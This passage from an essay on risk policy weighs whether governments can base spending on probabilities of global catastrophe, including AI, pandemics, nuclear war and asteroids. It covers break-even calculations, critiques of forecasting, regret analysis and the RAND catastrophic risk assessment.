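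Including future generations lowers the break-even probability much further. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. At $7 million per life, the programme would break even at a probability of about 1 in 70 billion. Almost any imaginable hazard would then pass the test, so the estimate of the risk would hardly matter. Decision theorists call this problem fanaticism, and Cremer and Kemp know of no pragmatic and consistent solution. They suggest ruling out far-fetched hazards with a simple plausibility threshold, but someone would have to decide how improbable a hazard must be to fall below it.

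### A case based on people alive today

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on the value of future generations. Many citizens do not think it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed, and a policy that assumed it would be could require governments to raise taxes sharply and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk. They argue instead that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to reduce the risk.

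Their calculation concerns catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a set of measures for the United States, including vaccine research, better monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit is then:

- 0.1 points × 5/9 (5 billion deaths in a world of 9 billion) = about 0.055 points less risk of death for each American;
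- 0.055% of 330 million people = 181,500 lives;
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion;
- $1.27 trillion, discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion.

The $7 million figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The figure is the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

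They say that the risk estimates need not be perfectly accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. They combine Ord's figures to get a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. On those figures, the measures would remove about 5% of the risk. If that proportion is right, the programme breaks even, with these cautious inputs, at a risk of about 1.15% a decade, or 11% a century, which is not very low.

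Ord's figures are above this level, but they are not quite the probabilities the calculation calls for. His 10% for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which need not kill 5 billion people. His 5% for nuclear war is the chance of a full-scale war, and the calculation assumes that any such war would kill that many. On the other hand, his 3% for engineered pandemics leaves out pandemics that would kill billions without causing an existential catastrophe.

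Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. At that reduction, with the Department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost, and the break-even risk falls to about 0.09% a decade. Even the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.13% a decade, would be high enough. But the measures would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk, which is a lot to expect.

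The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on how well the measures work as on how likely a catastrophe is. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, but acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail. Published medians from surveys and tournaments do not help much, because they are estimates of p rather than r.

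### The case against using AI probabilities

For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They do not object to forecasting as research or as a guide to private decisions, but they argue that governments have to justify policies to the people they burden. Companies and users who benefit from openly released AI models, for example, could reasonably ask why a speculative risk should deprive them of those models. They consider whether a forecaster could persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good forecasting record, and conclude that none of these works for AI.

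Estimates based on past cases need a reference class, a set of similar events. An insurer can use accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

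One defender of forecasting replied that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by 28 January and to 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Meanwhile, some news outlets published articles predicting that Russia would not invade.

This is a good example of forecasters responding to evidence, but they could draw on earlier invasions and follow troop movements. Nobody has comparable evidence about human extinction. A better reply is that without a reference class, low estimates are as hard to support as high ones.

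Narayanan and Kapoor also think that no theory is good enough to supply a probability for AI. They think asteroids are different, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and physicists can calculate how much dust would cause agriculture to collapse. Even for asteroids, the chance of recovery is guesswork. The difference between asteroids and AI is one of degree, but it is very large, because physics provides most of the asteroid estimate, while the comparisons between computers and the human brain that some forecasters use for AI do not address the loss of control.

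### Whether forecasters' skill can be tested

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement. Such judgements vary widely even among people who have studied the question for months. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

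Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot settle such disagreements. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each forecaster would have to make about 100 million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better one had the better score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

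This is too pessimistic, because their forecasters answer different questions and most of those questions do not concern rare events. If both forecasters answered the same questions, chance differences between two sets of events would disappear, and about 110,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough, and organisers could collect that many over several years. The more serious problem is that skill on such questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

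Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave possible underestimates aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

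They also suggested that anyone who used the estimates should trust forecasting specialists over AI experts. The tournament's short-term results weaken this advice, since the superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts. The results also don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that forecasts of AI milestones would be a good alternative, because both groups underestimated AI progress. However, these errors became obvious within three years, which could not happen with a forecast of extinction.

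### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide what to do. If it rejects the $10 billion programme because the risk is too speculative, it acts as though the probability were below 1%, assuming the other inputs are right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that the risk might also be high, so governments should check whether their policies would be good enough in that case.

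Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. An example from the defender of forecasting shows this, though not in the way intended. A sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic raises the first figure to one in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in 1,000 already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if the sceptic had called the risk "negligible" throughout.

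People can still misunderstand a number. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about technology because she put the probability of an AI disaster at only 15%. They said this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a figure of around 0.015%, so they too found a number useful for explaining what they meant.

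Their argument is strongest against very costly measures. Suppose that halting some kind of AI development would cost $10 trillion and halve the risk of extinction. If extinction is valued only as the loss of 330 million American lives at $7 million each, the break-even probability is about 0.9%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below this and the experts' 3% is above it, so the decision depends on which group is right, which remains unresolved. The $10 billion programme breaks even at about 0.04% on the same valuation, so either median would justify it.

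A government could therefore justify a measure to citizens by stating how high the risk would have to be for the measure to make sense, and why it thinks the risk is at least that high. This would not satisfy someone who thinks the state must not restrict people's freedom on contested grounds. The justification works better for public spending, whose cost taxpayers share, than for a ban whose cost falls on a few companies.

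### Choosing policies for a range of risks

Analysts can also compare policies without settling on a single probability. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and looking for robust solutions, which work reasonably well under many assumptions. One way to find them is to calculate each option's regret, the difference between its result and the best option's result at a given level of risk.

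Suppose a moderate programme costs $50 billion and removes 5% of a risk, while a drastic one costs $2 trillion and removes 30%. The catastrophe would again cost $100 trillion. The table shows the net benefit of each option in billions of dollars.

| Option | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Moderate programme | −45 | 0 | 450 | 550 |
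| Drastic programme | −1,970 | −1,700 | 1,000 | 1,970 |

The moderate programme has the smallest maximum regret, so a cautious official might choose it without deciding which level of risk is right. But the result depends on the range of risks considered. If the official also considers a risk of 30%, the moderate programme's maximum regret rises to 5,550, and the drastic programme becomes the best choice. Deciding whether to include 30% is a judgement about probability, even if it isn't stated as one.

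### Whose values the numbers carry

Cremer and Kemp are concerned about who makes these judgements. Most research on existential risk is done in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the money comes from a few very wealthy donors. Cremer and Kemp argue that such a small, unrepresentative group should not have special influence over risks that affect everyone, especially since some of its members already advise governments.

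Cremer and Kemp trace much of the problem to definitions. Under Bostrom's original definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction does. Many people would not want their government to spend money on preventing the first outcome. A probability that covers both hides this disagreement, and they warn that numbers can make personal values look objective. They note that journalists have repeatedly described Ord's one in six as the risk of extinction, although his definition is much broader.

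They also think that values affect which solutions researchers consider. Ord rates AI as the largest risk, but Cremer and Kemp complain that he recommends research into making it safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. Someone who sees advanced technology as essential to a good future will count a delay as a serious cost, while others may see it as the obvious precaution. These people disagree about C in the break-even formula, and can do so even if they accept the same probability.

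Their proposed remedy is to separate the study of how likely catastrophes are from the ethics of extinction and of different possible futures. Analysts would estimate the chance of outcomes that anyone could recognise, such as the death of half the population, and citizens or their representatives would decide how bad each outcome is and what they would give up to prevent it. This would remove many of the analysts' values from the estimate, but not all, because analysts would still choose which hazards to study and which evidence to trust. There would therefore still be a case for a more varied group of analysts.

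### The American government's assessment

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, which RAND carried out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered six hazards but gave numbers for only some of them.

| Hazard | Likelihood given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
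| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | An eruption about once every 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they occur, but an incomplete record and uncertain global effects |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of more than 4°C of warming | Good near-term predictions, but uncertain tipping points |
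| Nuclear war | Other people's estimates for this century, from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for accidents and engineered diseases |
| AI | No figure | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues gave two main reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. First, the evidence is too sparse for several hazards, and they doubted that even structured expert elicitation would give reliable figures for very new or poorly understood ones. Second, they thought that comparing such different hazards by probability would hide more information than it revealed. Instead, they described how each catastrophe could unfold, which parts of the process people understand, and where a government could intervene.

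Even in the table, most figures are probabilities of an event, not of an existential catastrophe. Willis and colleagues assessed only qualitatively how a disaster might lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction, because they had low confidence in current knowledge of that step. For supervolcanoes, humanity's survival so far puts a rough limit on the chance that an eruption causes extinction. If one erupts every 15,000 years, humanity has survived about 13 eruptions in 200,000 years. By the 3/n rule, the chance of extinction per eruption is probably below about 23%, assuming people today are no more vulnerable than their ancestors.

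Describing the steps is useful for finding ways to reduce a risk, but less useful for dividing a budget. An official with no figure for the risk from pandemics or AI cannot work out which of them another billion dollars would do more good on. Willis and colleagues also concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to do so. This too is a judgement about likelihood, and without numbers readers cannot tell whether the risk is rising by a tenth or tenfold.

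Leaving a hazard out of the calculation can be worse than using a poor estimate. Farber (2022) warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that ignoring possible catastrophes because they can't be quantified could seriously distort a cost-benefit analysis. Omitting a hazard gives the same total as setting its risk to zero. An analyst could avoid this by reporting the break-even probability, at which a policy's benefits would equal its costs, without claiming to know the actual probability.

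The RAND assessment had an audience because Congress had ordered it. Baum points out that most analysts of global catastrophes study them out of personal concern. Decision makers may not share their approach; the leaders of nuclear-armed states, for example, tend not to make decisions by comparing calculated risks. Baum therefore also looks for measures that serve goals the decision makers already have. The pandemic programme described by Shulman and Thornley could be one such measure, because a government that cared only about avoiding another COVID-19 would still have reason to fund it.
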